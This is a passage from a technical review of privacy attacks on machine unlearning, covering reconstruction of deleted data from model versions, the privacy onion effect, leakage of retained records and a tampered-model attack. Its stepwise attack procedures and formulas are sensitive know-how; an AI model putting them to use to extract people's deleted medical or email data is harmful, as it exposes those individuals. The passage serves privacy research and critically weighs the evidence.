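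g ≈ nH × (weights after − weights before)

The attacker estimates H from public data. If the model applies a single layer of weights to the record's features x, each class's part of g is a multiple of x, so g reveals the record.

The gradient also reveals the label, because for the constant feature it is negative only for the correct class. Each class's gradient for that feature is the probability the model gave the class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

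Bertran and colleagues also attacked models in which the data passes through a fixed transformation and only the final layer is trained, a common way to adapt an existing network. The attacker reconstructs the transformed version of the deleted record, then searches for an input that produces it. On small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, the reconstructions visibly resembled the deleted pictures.

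The team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Qian and colleagues use the same measure, along with mean squared error, for reconstruction in PrivUB. On images, the team's attack beat a simpler one that picks the public record whose predictions changed most between versions. The two attacks did about equally well against support vector machines, a type of classifier, trained on transformed income data.

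### Matching gradients in neural networks

In a deep network, H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to store. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves H out and treats the change in the weights as a direct substitute for the deleted image's gradient. This is a good approximation for gradient ascent, because a single step of that method changes the weights by the deleted data's gradient multiplied by the step size.

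The attacker then looks for an image that would have produced this gradient. As Du and colleagues summarise the attack, the attacker:

1. works out the deleted image's class by testing how the two versions respond to specially made inputs;
2. starts with an image of random pixels;
3. computes the original model's gradient for that image and class;
4. adjusts the pixels so that this gradient points in a direction closer to that of the weight change;
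5. repeats the last two steps until the image stops improving.

If Δ is the weight change and g the gradient of the trial image, the attacker tries to minimise

1 − (Δ · g) / (‖Δ‖ × ‖g‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity again, which depends only on direction. *UnlearnShield* (2026) explains that ordinary distance works badly because the gradients of the deleted data are close to zero in a model that has already trained on it. Suppose there are only two weights and Δ is (0.3, −0.4). The right image has a gradient of (0.003, −0.004) and a wrong one has (0.004, 0.003). The attacker can hardly tell them apart by their distances from Δ, which are 0.495 and 0.500, but can easily do so by their cosine similarities with Δ, which are 1 and 0.

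Hu and colleagues report that the attack works after both exact and approximate unlearning. The attacker needs no similar data and doesn't have to know which unlearning method the developer used. This makes the attack more practical than Bertran and colleagues' in one respect, although each attack requires the full weights of both model versions.

Many approximate methods also train on the retain set, which mixes the gradients of retained data into the weight change. *WARP* (2025) describes an attack that filters the weight change before reconstructing the deleted data. The filter removes directions that match the gradients of retained data in the unlearned model and keeps only directions that were active in the original model. Training on the retain set during unlearning therefore doesn't reliably hide the deleted data.

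In Hu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is a company that hosts the model. A developer uploads the original, later replaces it with the unlearned version, and assumes that the host won't compare them. But the host can provide its service honestly and still compare the two out of curiosity.

Access is even easier in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending weight updates to a central server instead of their data. If a hospital asks to remove a patient, the server receives the resulting update directly. *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious server that uses such updates to reconstruct the removed data. Other participants may be able to do the same if they receive the shared model just before and just after the removal, with no other update in between.

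### Reconstructing comments from a text classifier

Text is harder to reconstruct this way than images are. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the match improves, but can't change a word by a small amount. Du and colleagues' second attack, TULA-DR, therefore searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent tokens. The attacker adjusts those numbers gradually, then turns them back into words.

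TULA-DR was tested on models that classify comments. After gradient ascent had removed one comment from a training set of 1,000, the attack recovered over 80% of the comment's words from Pythia-1.4b, but only about 44% from OPT-1.3b. The two models are similar in size, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference.

A classifier outputs labels and no text, so nobody could have obtained the comments just by prompting the old version, but the deletion created a way to read them. However, removing a single short comment is close to the best case for the attacker, since the whole weight change comes from one text. If the developer had removed 50 comments together, the attacker would have had to separate 50 gradients.

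### Using the old model to steer the new one

Against language models that generate text, an attacker can use a simpler method that needs the models' probabilities but not their weights. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume that the attacker knows the beginning of a deleted text and wants the rest. An attacker with only the old model would let it continue the text, but one with both versions can favour words to which the old model assigns a higher probability than the new one does.

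Wu and colleagues describe the old model as the new one after it has moved part of the way towards the deleted data. If q is the probability of the next token in the deleted data, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how far the model moved, then

p_before ∝ p_after^(1−λ) × q^λ

Solving for q and writing w for 1/λ gives the score that the attack uses:

log q = log p_after + w(log p_before − log p_after)

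When w is 1, this is the old model. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the versions. The team set w to 2.0 for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and 1.4 for Llama2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters.

The formula can give a high score to a token that is very unlikely under both models if it is even less likely under the new one. To prevent this, the attack keeps only tokens whose probability under the old model is at least γ times that of the old model's most likely token, with γ set to 0.00001.

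In an invented example, w is 2, so q is proportional to p_before²/p_after. The text so far is a patient's name and date of birth, followed by "diagnosed with".

| Next word | Old model | New model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 40% | 45% | 0.36 |
| lupus | 30% | 5% | 1.80 |
| asthma | 20% | 25% | 0.16 |
| xylophone | 0.0002% | 0.0000000001% | 4.00 |

The old model alone would continue with "diabetes", its most probable word, which is common across patients' records. "Xylophone" has the highest score, but its probability in the old model is below the cut-off of 0.00001 × 40% = 0.0004%, so the filter removes it. The attack chooses "lupus", the word whose probability fell most when the developer removed this patient's data.

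#### How much the second version adds

To test the attack on exact unlearning, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on a whole dataset, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model without 10% of the texts. The attacker received the first half of each deleted text. The table shows the percentage of these texts for which the attack reproduced the second half exactly. WMDP is a benchmark about hazardous knowledge.

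| Dataset and model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Having both versions helped in every case, and it more than doubled the success rate for Phi-1.5 on MUSE and WMDP. The added leakage is the difference between the last two columns. For Llama2-7B on MUSE, someone with only the old model could already extract 38.4% of the texts, and having both versions added 5.4 percentage points. With only the new version, the rate fell to 1.3%.

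The gain also shrank as the team trained the old model for longer. If the old model can already recite a text, comparing the two versions adds little. The attack helps most when the old model has partly memorised a text, as in the example, where it ranked "lupus" second. This may be common in models trained to generalise well, but it means that the texts most at risk are often ones the old version would have leaked anyway.

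The attack makes a strong assumption that the attacker already knows half of each text. A stranger is unlikely to have the first half of a private email. The assumption is more plausible for medical or legal records, which often begin with a name, a date of birth and standard headings. Wu and colleagues tested this situation with an artificial set of medical records, but even there the attacker has to know which patient to look for.

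The models were also small, and had trained on the texts during fine-tuning, when a model sees a limited dataset several times. Both versions started from the same pretrained model. If a company retrained a large model from random starting weights, the model's predictions would also change for reasons unrelated to the deletion, which would add noise to the comparison. Wu and colleagues also found the best values of w by testing on texts whose endings they knew, but a real attacker wouldn't know the endings of the deleted texts.

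Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the old weights could use probabilities saved during an earlier extraction attempt. This would work only until the attack's text differs from what the old model wrote. In the example, the attacker would have the old model's probabilities for what follows "diabetes" but would need those for what follows "lupus". The attack is more realistic when the old model is still available, and the final version of their paper, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, presents it as a risk in settings that expose both models, such as when weights are open.

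### Finding deleted text without knowing how it begins

With the attack in *TRACE* (2026), an attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning doesn't need to know the opening words. A language model stores an embedding for every token in its vocabulary. When a developer runs gradient ascent on a few texts, only the embeddings of tokens in those texts change. The attacker can list the tokens whose embeddings changed and use that list to assemble the deleted texts.

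Starting with tokens that could open a sentence, such as those with a capital letter, the attack tries adding each token on the list, scores the results, keeps the best and repeats. The score uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. If a model gives every token a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. The score is

(perplexity after − perplexity before) / (perplexity before)^A

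The numerator is large if unlearning made the text less probable, and the denominator penalises text that was already improbable under the old model. The exponent A equals α + β × log(length), so the penalty grows with length, as the attacker can expect longer text to make sense. With α at 2 and β at 0.5, three invented candidates of ten tokens each would score as follows.

| Candidate | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Score |
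|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | 3 | 20 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary sentence | 3 | 3.1 | 0.003 |
| Jumbled words | 500 | 900 | 0.000001 |

A search like this tends to fill up with variants of one promising sentence, so TRACE works in two stages. It first keeps many different openings, ranking them once with a mild penalty and once with a strict one. When the remaining openings fall into few enough groups, it completes them one at a time, skipping any that resemble a text it has already finished.

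The main tests deleted eight texts at a time and repeated this with ten different batches. The table gives the percentage of texts that the attack reproduced exactly from Llama2-7B. The comparison attack searches the same way but ranks candidates only by the old model's perplexity.

| Dataset and unlearning method | TRACE | Ranking by old model only |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, gradient ascent | 95.0 | 28.8 |
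| TOFU, NPO | 93.8 | 28.8 |
| TOFU, NPO with retain-set outputs held close | 96.3 | 7.5 |
| MUSE, gradient ascent | 93.8 | 37.5 |
| MUSE, NPO | 95.0 | 37.5 |
| MUSE, NPO with retain-set outputs held close | 96.3 | 13.8 |

The comparison attack uses the list of changed tokens, so it isn't a true one-version attack. An attacker with only the old model would have to search the whole vocabulary and would probably find less. The comparison attack does worst when unlearning also uses retained texts. Those texts probably add their own tokens to the list, and an attacker who looks only for fluent text then can't tell a deleted sentence from a retained one.

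When the developer deleted 128 texts at once, TRACE still reproduced 71% to 74% of them exactly. This score counts the deleted texts that appear anywhere in TRACE's output and does not penalize false ones. TRACE also searched for one and a half times as many texts as the developer had deleted. An attacker would therefore get most of the deleted texts mixed with others that may be wrong, and would have to decide which to believe.

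Most of these tests use short texts, with single questions and answers in TOFU and sentences from news articles in MUSE. Another test compared TRACE with Wu and colleagues' attack, using biomedical passages of 512 tokens. On Llama2-7B, TRACE's output overlapped with the deleted passages more than twice as much as theirs did, even though only their attack received the first ten words. Wu and colleagues' attack normally gets half of each text, however, so the comparison doesn't show that TRACE would do better in their setting.

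#### Why retraining helps in one case and not in another

Retraining protected the deleted texts far better than approximate unlearning did. TRACE reproduced 5% of them exactly after retraining and 51% after NPO. The reverse happened in most of the image tests of membership attacks, where retraining often left deleted records more exposed. In linear regression, Bertran and colleagues' attack was nearly perfect even after full retraining.

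The likely reason is noise in the weights. A linear regression has only one best set of coefficients for a given dataset, so any change after a deletion must come from the deleted record. When a developer fine-tunes a language model again without some texts, the run uses all the retained texts and may process them in a different order. Nearly every weight then ends up slightly different, and the list of changed tokens no longer shows which texts were deleted. An approximate method starts from the finished model and makes a small update based mainly on the deleted texts, so the changes reveal their content much more clearly.

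Membership attacks are less sensitive to this noise because they test only a record that the attacker already has. Retraining is therefore better at preventing attackers from discovering an unknown text than at preventing them from confirming that a text they already have was used in training. It doesn't prevent discovery completely, as the remaining 5% shows. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model.

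Recovery also depends on how well the old model memorized the texts. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, TRACE reproduced 51% of texts after NPO when the original model had trained on them four times, and 84% when it had trained on them six times. The other main tests used five passes. Large models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so these rates probably overstate the risk for an ordinary web page. They are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small collection of customer records.

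Compressing the new version before releasing it gave almost no protection. TRACE still reproduced 95% of the MUSE texts after the unlearned Llama2-7B was compressed to 4 bits per weight.

### Reconstruction without the weights

TRACE can also run on probabilities alone. Without weights to compare, the attacker can't list the tokens that changed and has to consider the whole vocabulary at every step. The next table shows exact-match percentages on MUSE for TinyLlama after NPO.

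| Times the original trained on each text | With weights | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 83.8 | 57.5 |

Withholding the weights reduced the leakage but left more than a quarter of the texts exposed in the best case. The attacker still needs to query the old version during the search, because the search creates new candidate sentences whose probabilities couldn't have been saved beforehand. A company that shuts down the old version and returns only text would block this form of the attack.

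*ReTrace*, presented at a 2026 conference, replaces the step-by-step search with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good attempts. A generator proposes images or texts and earns a higher reward when the two versions of the model respond to a proposal differently in the way unlearning would cause. In theory, training multiplies the probability of each proposal by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, so the generator mostly produces the kind of data that the developer removed.

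The attack recovered up to 73.1% of individual deleted records, and its output was closer to the distribution of the deleted data than that of the attacks by Hu and colleagues and by Bertran and colleagues. On text, its BLEU score, which measures the overlap of short word sequences, was nearly twice that of other attacks that use only the models' outputs. If those other scores were low, the recovered text could still be hard to read. The largest model attacked was DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots, though strong evidence about small classifiers.

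Hu and colleagues' second attack recovers only the class of the deleted data, rather than the full record, and works through an ordinary online service. The attacker makes a few test inputs, records the old model's predictions for them, and sends the same inputs again after the update. When a developer unlearns examples of one class, the model assigns that class a lower probability, so the attacker can identify the class of the deleted data by checking which probability dropped.

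Of the attacks here, only this one can work from saved answers alone, because the attacker can choose the test inputs before the deletion without knowing whose data the developer will remove. The class may be of little interest in a model that recognises cats and trucks, but in a model that sorts patients by diagnosis, the class is the diagnosis. Someone who knows that a particular patient asked for deletion that week could link that diagnosis to the patient.

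## Whether deletion exposes people whose data stays in

Most people in a training set never ask for deletion, but each deletion changes the model trained on their data. The new model may reveal more about them than the old one did, or an attacker with both versions may learn more from the pair than from either alone. Both risks have to be measured against how exposed the same people were before the deletion, not against a retrained model, because retraining can itself cause the exposure.

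### The privacy onion effect

Membership attacks succeed mainly against a minority of unusual records, so a developer might hope to make a model private by removing those records. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images. They used LiRA, the membership attack that Hayes and colleagues later adapted into U-LiRA, and proceeded as follows:

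1. They trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of the images, and scored every image by how often the attack correctly worked out whether a model had trained on it.
2. They removed the 5,000 images with the highest scores, which were mostly untypical and sometimes mislabelled.
3. They trained new models on the other 45,000 images and repeated the attack.

On CIFAR-10, the attack originally identified 1.5% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that would stay in the training set, so the team expected that rate after removing the others. The actual rate was 0.6%. The removal therefore lowered the average for the training set, but the attack became about six times as likely to identify an image that stayed.

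The team calls this an onion effect because removing one layer of exposed records reveals another. The simplest example is a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary. The boundary's position depends only on the training records closest to it, so those records are the ones that leak. If a developer deletes them and retrains, the boundary depends on the next closest records, and those leak instead.

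Carlini and colleagues ruled out four other explanations:

- **Noise in the scores.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same in both.
- **A smaller training set.** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed ones, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Freed capacity.** A model might use the room left by the removed images to memorise others. The team filled that room with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, but the retained images stayed just as exposed.
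- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after the team removed 5,275 duplicated images from the dataset.

The remaining explanation is that unusual records make one another harder to detect. A membership attack has to distinguish models that trained on an image from models that didn't. If the dataset contains several similar odd images, a model can handle any one of them fairly well without having trained on it, because it learned from the others. Once the others are removed, training on the image makes a much bigger difference to how well the model handles it.

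To test this, the team took the ten images whose exposure had risen most, leaving out any with duplicates. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the attack's accuracy on these ten from 71% to 90%. Removing just 25 images, chosen separately for each target, raised it to 82%. For ten random targets, the best choice of 25 raised accuracy only from 67% to 71%, so most records don't depend on a few neighbours in this way.

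A company could easily receive 25 deletion requests, but they are unlikely to come from the 25 people whose data most affects one other person's exposure. Carlini and colleagues argue that people who learn they are at high risk may be the most likely to request deletion. But few people can measure their own risk, and random removals had no visible effect. The experiment better matches a company that audits its model and removes the most exposed records on its own initiative. That company would have to repeat the audit after retraining, because the earlier scores would no longer apply.

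In each of these cases, retraining worked correctly and produced the model that the developer would have had if the removed records had never been collected. The people whose data stayed in are more exposed in that model than in the original, but they were safer in the original only because other people's data happened to hide theirs.

### New email addresses after each deletion

The same effect can make a language model print a stranger's email address. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) took addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of employees' emails, and inserted each one only once into Wikipedia passages. They checked that GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, didn't already produce the addresses, then fine-tuned it on these passages.

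The attack used 25,000 fixed prompts, each ten tokens of ordinary web text. The model continued each prompt for 256 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. An address counted as leaked if it appeared anywhere in this output. The researchers then removed every leaked address from the training data, fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data, and repeated the attack with the same prompts.

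The first update stopped the original addresses from leaking, but the new model produced others that the first model had not revealed. The team removed those too, and more appeared. The prompts produced no further addresses only after the fourth update.

Retraining involves chance, so a second model might reveal different addresses even without a deletion. To check, the team trained five more models on the unchanged data and sent them the same prompts. The models trained after a removal revealed more unique addresses than any of these five, whether the team had removed the leaked addresses or a random 10% of the addresses.

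The addresses that leaked later had been close to leaking from the start. The original model gave them perplexity similar to that of the addresses that leaked first, and lower than that of addresses that never leaked.

This supports the idea of a second layer, but it also makes the added harm harder to judge. Borkar and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or random sampling could reveal more addresses, so a persistent attacker might have extracted some of the "new" addresses from the original model. The change still matters for the people concerned, since their addresses now appear in response to unrelated text.

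The number of new addresses also doesn't show whether total leakage rose, because other addresses may have stopped leaking. That may be why random removal exposed new addresses here but had no visible effect on the overall success rate in Carlini and colleagues' image experiments.

#### Adding people's data can expose others too

Borkar and colleagues also tested the opposite change, adding addresses. They shuffled the addresses and built ten datasets, the first with 10% of them and each later one adding another 10%. They fine-tuned a fresh model on each dataset and sampled each token of its answers from the 40 most probable. The model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283.

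Some of that increase comes from there being more addresses to leak, but the existing ones also leaked more. In 41 of 45 comparisons, more of the addresses in a smaller dataset leaked from a model trained on a larger dataset than from the model trained on the smaller one. Leakage of the first 10% of addresses rose more than sevenfold once the other 90% were added.

Adding data and removing it can both expose people. Because the team had shuffled the addresses, going from a larger dataset to a smaller one is the same as deleting addresses at random. Read in that direction, the 41 comparisons show that random deletion usually made the remaining addresses safer as a group. The removal experiment shows that removing data can still expose some individual addresses. The two experiments sampled text differently, so their numbers can't be combined, but together they are evidence against the idea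 that deletion generally makes things worse for people whose data stays in.

When Borkar and colleagues continued fine-tuning a model on new passages instead of starting again, 177 addresses from earlier passages became extractable only later. Most did so because later passages shared names with them. When the team removed those later passages and repeated the training, all but 10 of the addresses stayed hidden. Many approximate unlearning methods also continue training on retained data and might have the same effect, but the only unlearning method the team tested was full retraining.

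### What approximate unlearning does to everyone else

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 19 approximate unlearning methods. They fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails. They then used each method to try to remove 20% of the personal details, and tested what happened to the other 80%.

The team asked for each detail directly, then with a few example answers in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning the model on 50 examples. The table shows how often, in per cent, some of the models revealed details that nobody had asked to remove. The figures for the first and last models cover all the personal details. Random mapping trains the model on altered answers to forget-set questions.

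| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.4 | 0.6 | 54.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.1 | 58.2 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.3 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.0 | 31.2 | 65.5 |
| Random mapping | 28.3 | 37.2 | 21.8 |
| Random mapping with retain-set training | 38.9 | 37.1 | 63.1 |
| Never trained on the personal details | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 |

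After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, direct questions revealed almost nothing even about people who hadn't asked for deletion. But fine-tuning brought their details back to nearly the original level. Losing those details would also be a problem for a developer if the model's task required them.

Random mapping, by contrast, roughly doubled or nearly tripled leakage under direct questions. The team suggests that training on alternative answers can reinforce memorised patterns instead of erasing them. The model may also simply have become more used to answering this kind of question. A few examples in the prompt alone raised the original model's rate from 14.5% to 29.9%, about the level plain random mapping reached under direct questions. Whatever the cause, people who had not requested deletion became easier to expose with a direct question after the unlearning.

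The experiment's retain set contained only news articles, so the methods were not set up to preserve the other people's details. A company deleting data would normally include its remaining customers' records in the retain set, which would probably reduce the spread. However, continued training on those records could cause a different problem. According to *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Hayes and colleagues noted that unlearned models may overfit more severely to retained data.

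#### Who is affected

The effect on other people was almost unrelated to their social ties. The team measured how much less probable each person's details became and found a correlation of −0.05 with that person's position in the Enron email network. A company therefore couldn't use who emailed whom to predict who would be affected.

Similarity between gradients was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. The reason lies in how gradient ascent works. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of two records' losses and η is the step size, one step of gradient ascent on record j moves the weights by ηgⱼ. The loss on record i then changes by approximately

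η × (gᵢ · gⱼ)

Unlearning record j also makes record i less probable if the two gradients point in similar directions, but makes i more probable, and perhaps easier to extract, if they point in opposite directions. The strong correlation for gradient ascent is therefore close to what the mathematics predicts. A developer could do the same calculation before a deletion to find retained records that need checking afterwards.

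### Using deletion to expose someone

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could expose a particular person by choosing which records to have deleted. They tried this on ten images that the attack could hardly identify at first. Removing the 25 most influential images for each target raised the attack's average accuracy from 51% to 57%, and to 61% for some targets. The gain is modest, and the attacker has to know which records matter and be able to get them deleted.

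Most services let people delete only their own data. An attacker could contribute 25 records similar to the target's and withdraw them later, but retraining would only return the target's exposure to its earlier level. To raise it above that level, the attacker would need to control records already in the training data or persuade their owners to withdraw them.

Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forget to Flourish*, describe a more powerful attack, which uses unlearning to tamper with a model before its victim trains it. Many companies download a pretrained model from a public platform and fine-tune it on their own data. In this attack:

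1. the attacker downloads a pretrained model and collects texts that the victim may use for fine-tuning;
2. the attacker makes noisy copies of these texts, for example by changing 30% of the words;
3. the attacker runs gradient ascent on the noisy copies, with a limit on how much the model's loss on ordinary text may rise;
4. the attacker publishes the altered model, and the victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on private data;
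5. the attacker queries the finished model.

The idea comes from a standard remedy for overfitting, in which developers often train on slightly altered copies of their data so that a model learns general patterns instead of exact examples. Unlearning such copies has the opposite effect, so fine-tuning then lowers the loss on the victim's exact texts much more than on similar texts outside the training data, which makes the victim's texts stand out.

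Rashid and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B. On a dataset that mixed Wikipedia text with personal data, a membership attack identified 19.2% of the fine-tuning texts at a 1% false-positive rate when the victim started from a clean model. The same kind of attack identified 61.6% when the victim started from the altered model. The attacker could also extract more texts from the altered model when given the first fifth of each one. The number extracted rose from 93 to 177 out of 500 news texts, and from 8 to 32 out of 500 texts with personal data.

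The attack depends on good guesses about the victim's data, since the attacker needs either candidate texts or their opening words. It also worked less well when the victim fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, raising the number of extracted news texts only from 6 to 18. The loss in model quality was negligible on news, but on the dataset with personal data, the membership attacks raised the fully fine-tuned Llama model's perplexity from 9.15 to about 11. Rashid and colleagues call the loss negligible, but a victim who also fine-tuned a clean copy might notice the increase.

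Nobody in this experiment asked for a deletion, and the victims' data entered the model only after the unlearning, so the results aren't evidence that deletions made in good faith expose retained data. But they do show that a company should be as careful about the source of an "unlearned" model as about any other download.

### Finding retained records with two versions

An attacker with both versions can look for records whose scores stay the same. *Dual-View Inference Attack* describes such an attack, DVIA, for image classifiers. It assumes that a model has memorised the retained images and remains confident about them after retraining, while its confidence in unseen images shifts. The attacker asks both versions about an image and calculates

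Δ = probability of the correct label after − probability before

This difference lies between −1 and 1, so the attack converts it to log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), which has no upper or lower limit and is better suited to a normal distribution. The attack uses shadow models to estimate one distribution of converted scores for retained images and another for unseen images. It classifies an image as retained if the image's score is more likely under the first distribution.

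Suppose the converted scores of retained images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and those of unseen images have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the probability for a photograph falls from 99% to 97%, Δ is −0.02 and the converted score is −0.04. At that score, the curve for retained images has a height of 5.8 and the curve for unseen images has a height of 0.64, so the photograph is about nine times as likely to be retained as unseen. If the probability falls from 80% to 50%, the converted score is −0.62, which is practically impossible for a retained image under these invented figures.

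The main experiments deleted 5% of the training images and retrained. The table gives the attack's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on retained and on unseen images. Random guessing would score 0.5. SVHN is a set of house number photos, and ALLCNN is a simpler image network than ResNet18.

| Data and network | Old version's confidence | New version's confidence | Both (DVIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
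| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 0.822 | 0.833 | 0.914 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.821 |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.822 |

The new version alone was at most 1.6 percentage points more revealing than the old one. Most of the attacker's gain came from having both versions. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, having the second version as well cut the attacker's errors from about 14% to 6%.

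#### Is the deletion the cause?

All of these models had memorised their training data. Their accuracy on retained images was 100% before and after retraining, which left little room for their confidence to change. The original ResNet18 classified 81.28% of unseen CIFAR-10 images correctly. A model that fits its training data less closely would probably give less stable answers for retained images, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart with this attack.

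The retrained ResNet18 was also much worse than the original, with accuracy on unseen images falling 14 points to 67.12%. The paper attributes this to the network's complex structure, but the loss is surprisingly large for removing 5% of the data, and part of it could come from an unlucky training run. Such a run would change the model's answers for many unseen images but not for memorised ones, which is the pattern the attack detects.

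The attack also gained about 12 points on SVHN, where ResNet18 lost less than one point of accuracy, so the attack doesn't depend on a fall of that size. But two models trained separately on identical data also disagree more about unseen images than about memorised ones. To measure how much the deletion itself contributes, researchers would have to train the model twice on the full dataset and run DVIA on that pair. Borkar and colleagues used a control of this kind for email addresses. The DVIA experiments compare attacks that use two versions of the model with attacks that use one, so they show that a second model helps the attacker but not that the deletion makes it useful.

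The results for approximate methods fit this explanation. DVIA was less accurate after approximate unlearning than after retraining, and an approximate method adds less random variation than a new training run because it starts from the original weights. The paper gives a different reason, that approximate methods disturb the model's behaviour on retained data more, and both explanations could be true.

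The paper also offers a theoretical argument. It defines the "privacy knowledge gain" as

I(M; both versions' answers) − I(M; one version's answers)

where M is whether a record is in the retain set and I measures how much the answers reduce the attacker's uncertainty about it. This gain can never be negative, because an attacker can ignore the second version. The paper argues that it is positive whenever the change between versions differs for retained and unseen records, although its proof also requires that one version doesn't already provide the same information. The argument applies to any two models that differ in this way, whatever caused the difference.

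### Sorting records into retained, deleted and unseen

DVIA uses only the change in confidence between the original and unlearned models, so it can misclassify an easy unseen image as retained if both models give the correct label high probability. TC-UMIA, the three-class attack in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, uses the level of confidence as well as the change. It trains a small neural network on shadow models' outputs, using either the two probabilities of the correct label or their sum and difference.

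Both the sum and the difference of the two versions' probabilities are needed to tell retained, deleted and unseen records apart. Suppose the two versions give the correct label probabilities of 97% and 97% for a retained record, 97% and 70% for a deleted one, and 69% and 69% for an unseen one. The difference is 0.27 for the deleted record and zero for the other two, so the sum is needed to distinguish the retained record (1.94) from the unseen one (1.38).

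TC-UMIA reports a result that conflicts with DVIA's main assumption. After 1% of CIFAR-100 was deleted and a ResNet-18 was retrained, the probabilities for both retained and unseen images changed so little that the change alone could not separate the two groups. DVIA's experiments removed more data, and in some of them the new model was much less accurate. How well an attacker can identify retained records from the change alone therefore seems to depend heavily on how the developer retrains.

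#### Does a higher "member" rate mean more leakage?

The paper also reports that retained images become easier to identify as training data from the retrained model alone. The evidence comes from running ML-leaks, an older membership attack, once on the original ResNet-18 and once on the retrained one. The table shows the percentage of retained images that the attack classed as training data.

| Dataset | Before deletion | After deletion | Rise in points |
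|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 72.30 | 83.43 | 11.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.27 | 90.87 | 10.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.00 | 90.65 | 8.65 |
| CINIC-10 | 76.04 | 82.59 | 6.55 |

(Another table in the paper gives 92.87% instead of 90.87% for CIFAR-10 after deletion.)

These percentages are true-positive rates, so they don't measure how many unseen images the attack also classed as training data. An attack that classed every image as training data would score 100% without distinguishing retained images from unseen ones. Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 retained and 1,000 unseen images, and the false positives rise along with the true positives (the false-positive counts are invented).

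| | Retained images flagged | Unseen images flagged | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 803 | 300 | 75.2% |
| After deletion | 909 | 450 | 73.0% |

The attack flags 106 more retained images after the deletion, but it is also less accurate, and a flag is weaker evidence than before. Showing that the deletion increased leakage would require a higher true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate.

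Other figures in the paper suggest a much smaller effect. The model's accuracy was 24.21 percentage points higher on retained data than on unseen data before the deletion, and 26.43 points higher afterwards. An attacker could use this gap by guessing that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. That attack's balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, so it would have risen from 62.1% to 63.2%. Better attacks might gain more, but this one would gain about one point, compared with increases of 7 to 11 points in the table.

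The paper presents the higher rates as an onion effect across the whole retain set, but it deleted only a random 2% of the training data. Carlini and colleagues removed a random 10% and saw almost no change in their attack's success, using a measure that accounts for false positives. A shift in how readily ML-leaks flags images would explain both results.

A separate test, which varied the images the developer removed, gave mixed evidence for the onion effect. On CIFAR-10, TC-UMIA recognised retained images better after the developer removed outliers (an F1 score of 79.6) than after they removed typical images (45.3), as the effect would predict. But it did worse after they removed the images most vulnerable to attack (59.1) than after they removed the least vulnerable (81.3). The scores are an imperfect test of the effect because they also depend on how well the attack separates retained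 images from deleted ones.

The paper does report TC-UMIA's results at a fixed false-positive rate. The next table shows how many retained images the attack identified at a 5% false-positive rate after a ResNet-18 was retrained, along with the retrained model's accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on test images | Retained images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 97.8% | 61.9% | 12.7% |
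| CIFAR-100 | 98.2% | 31.1% | 44.3% |
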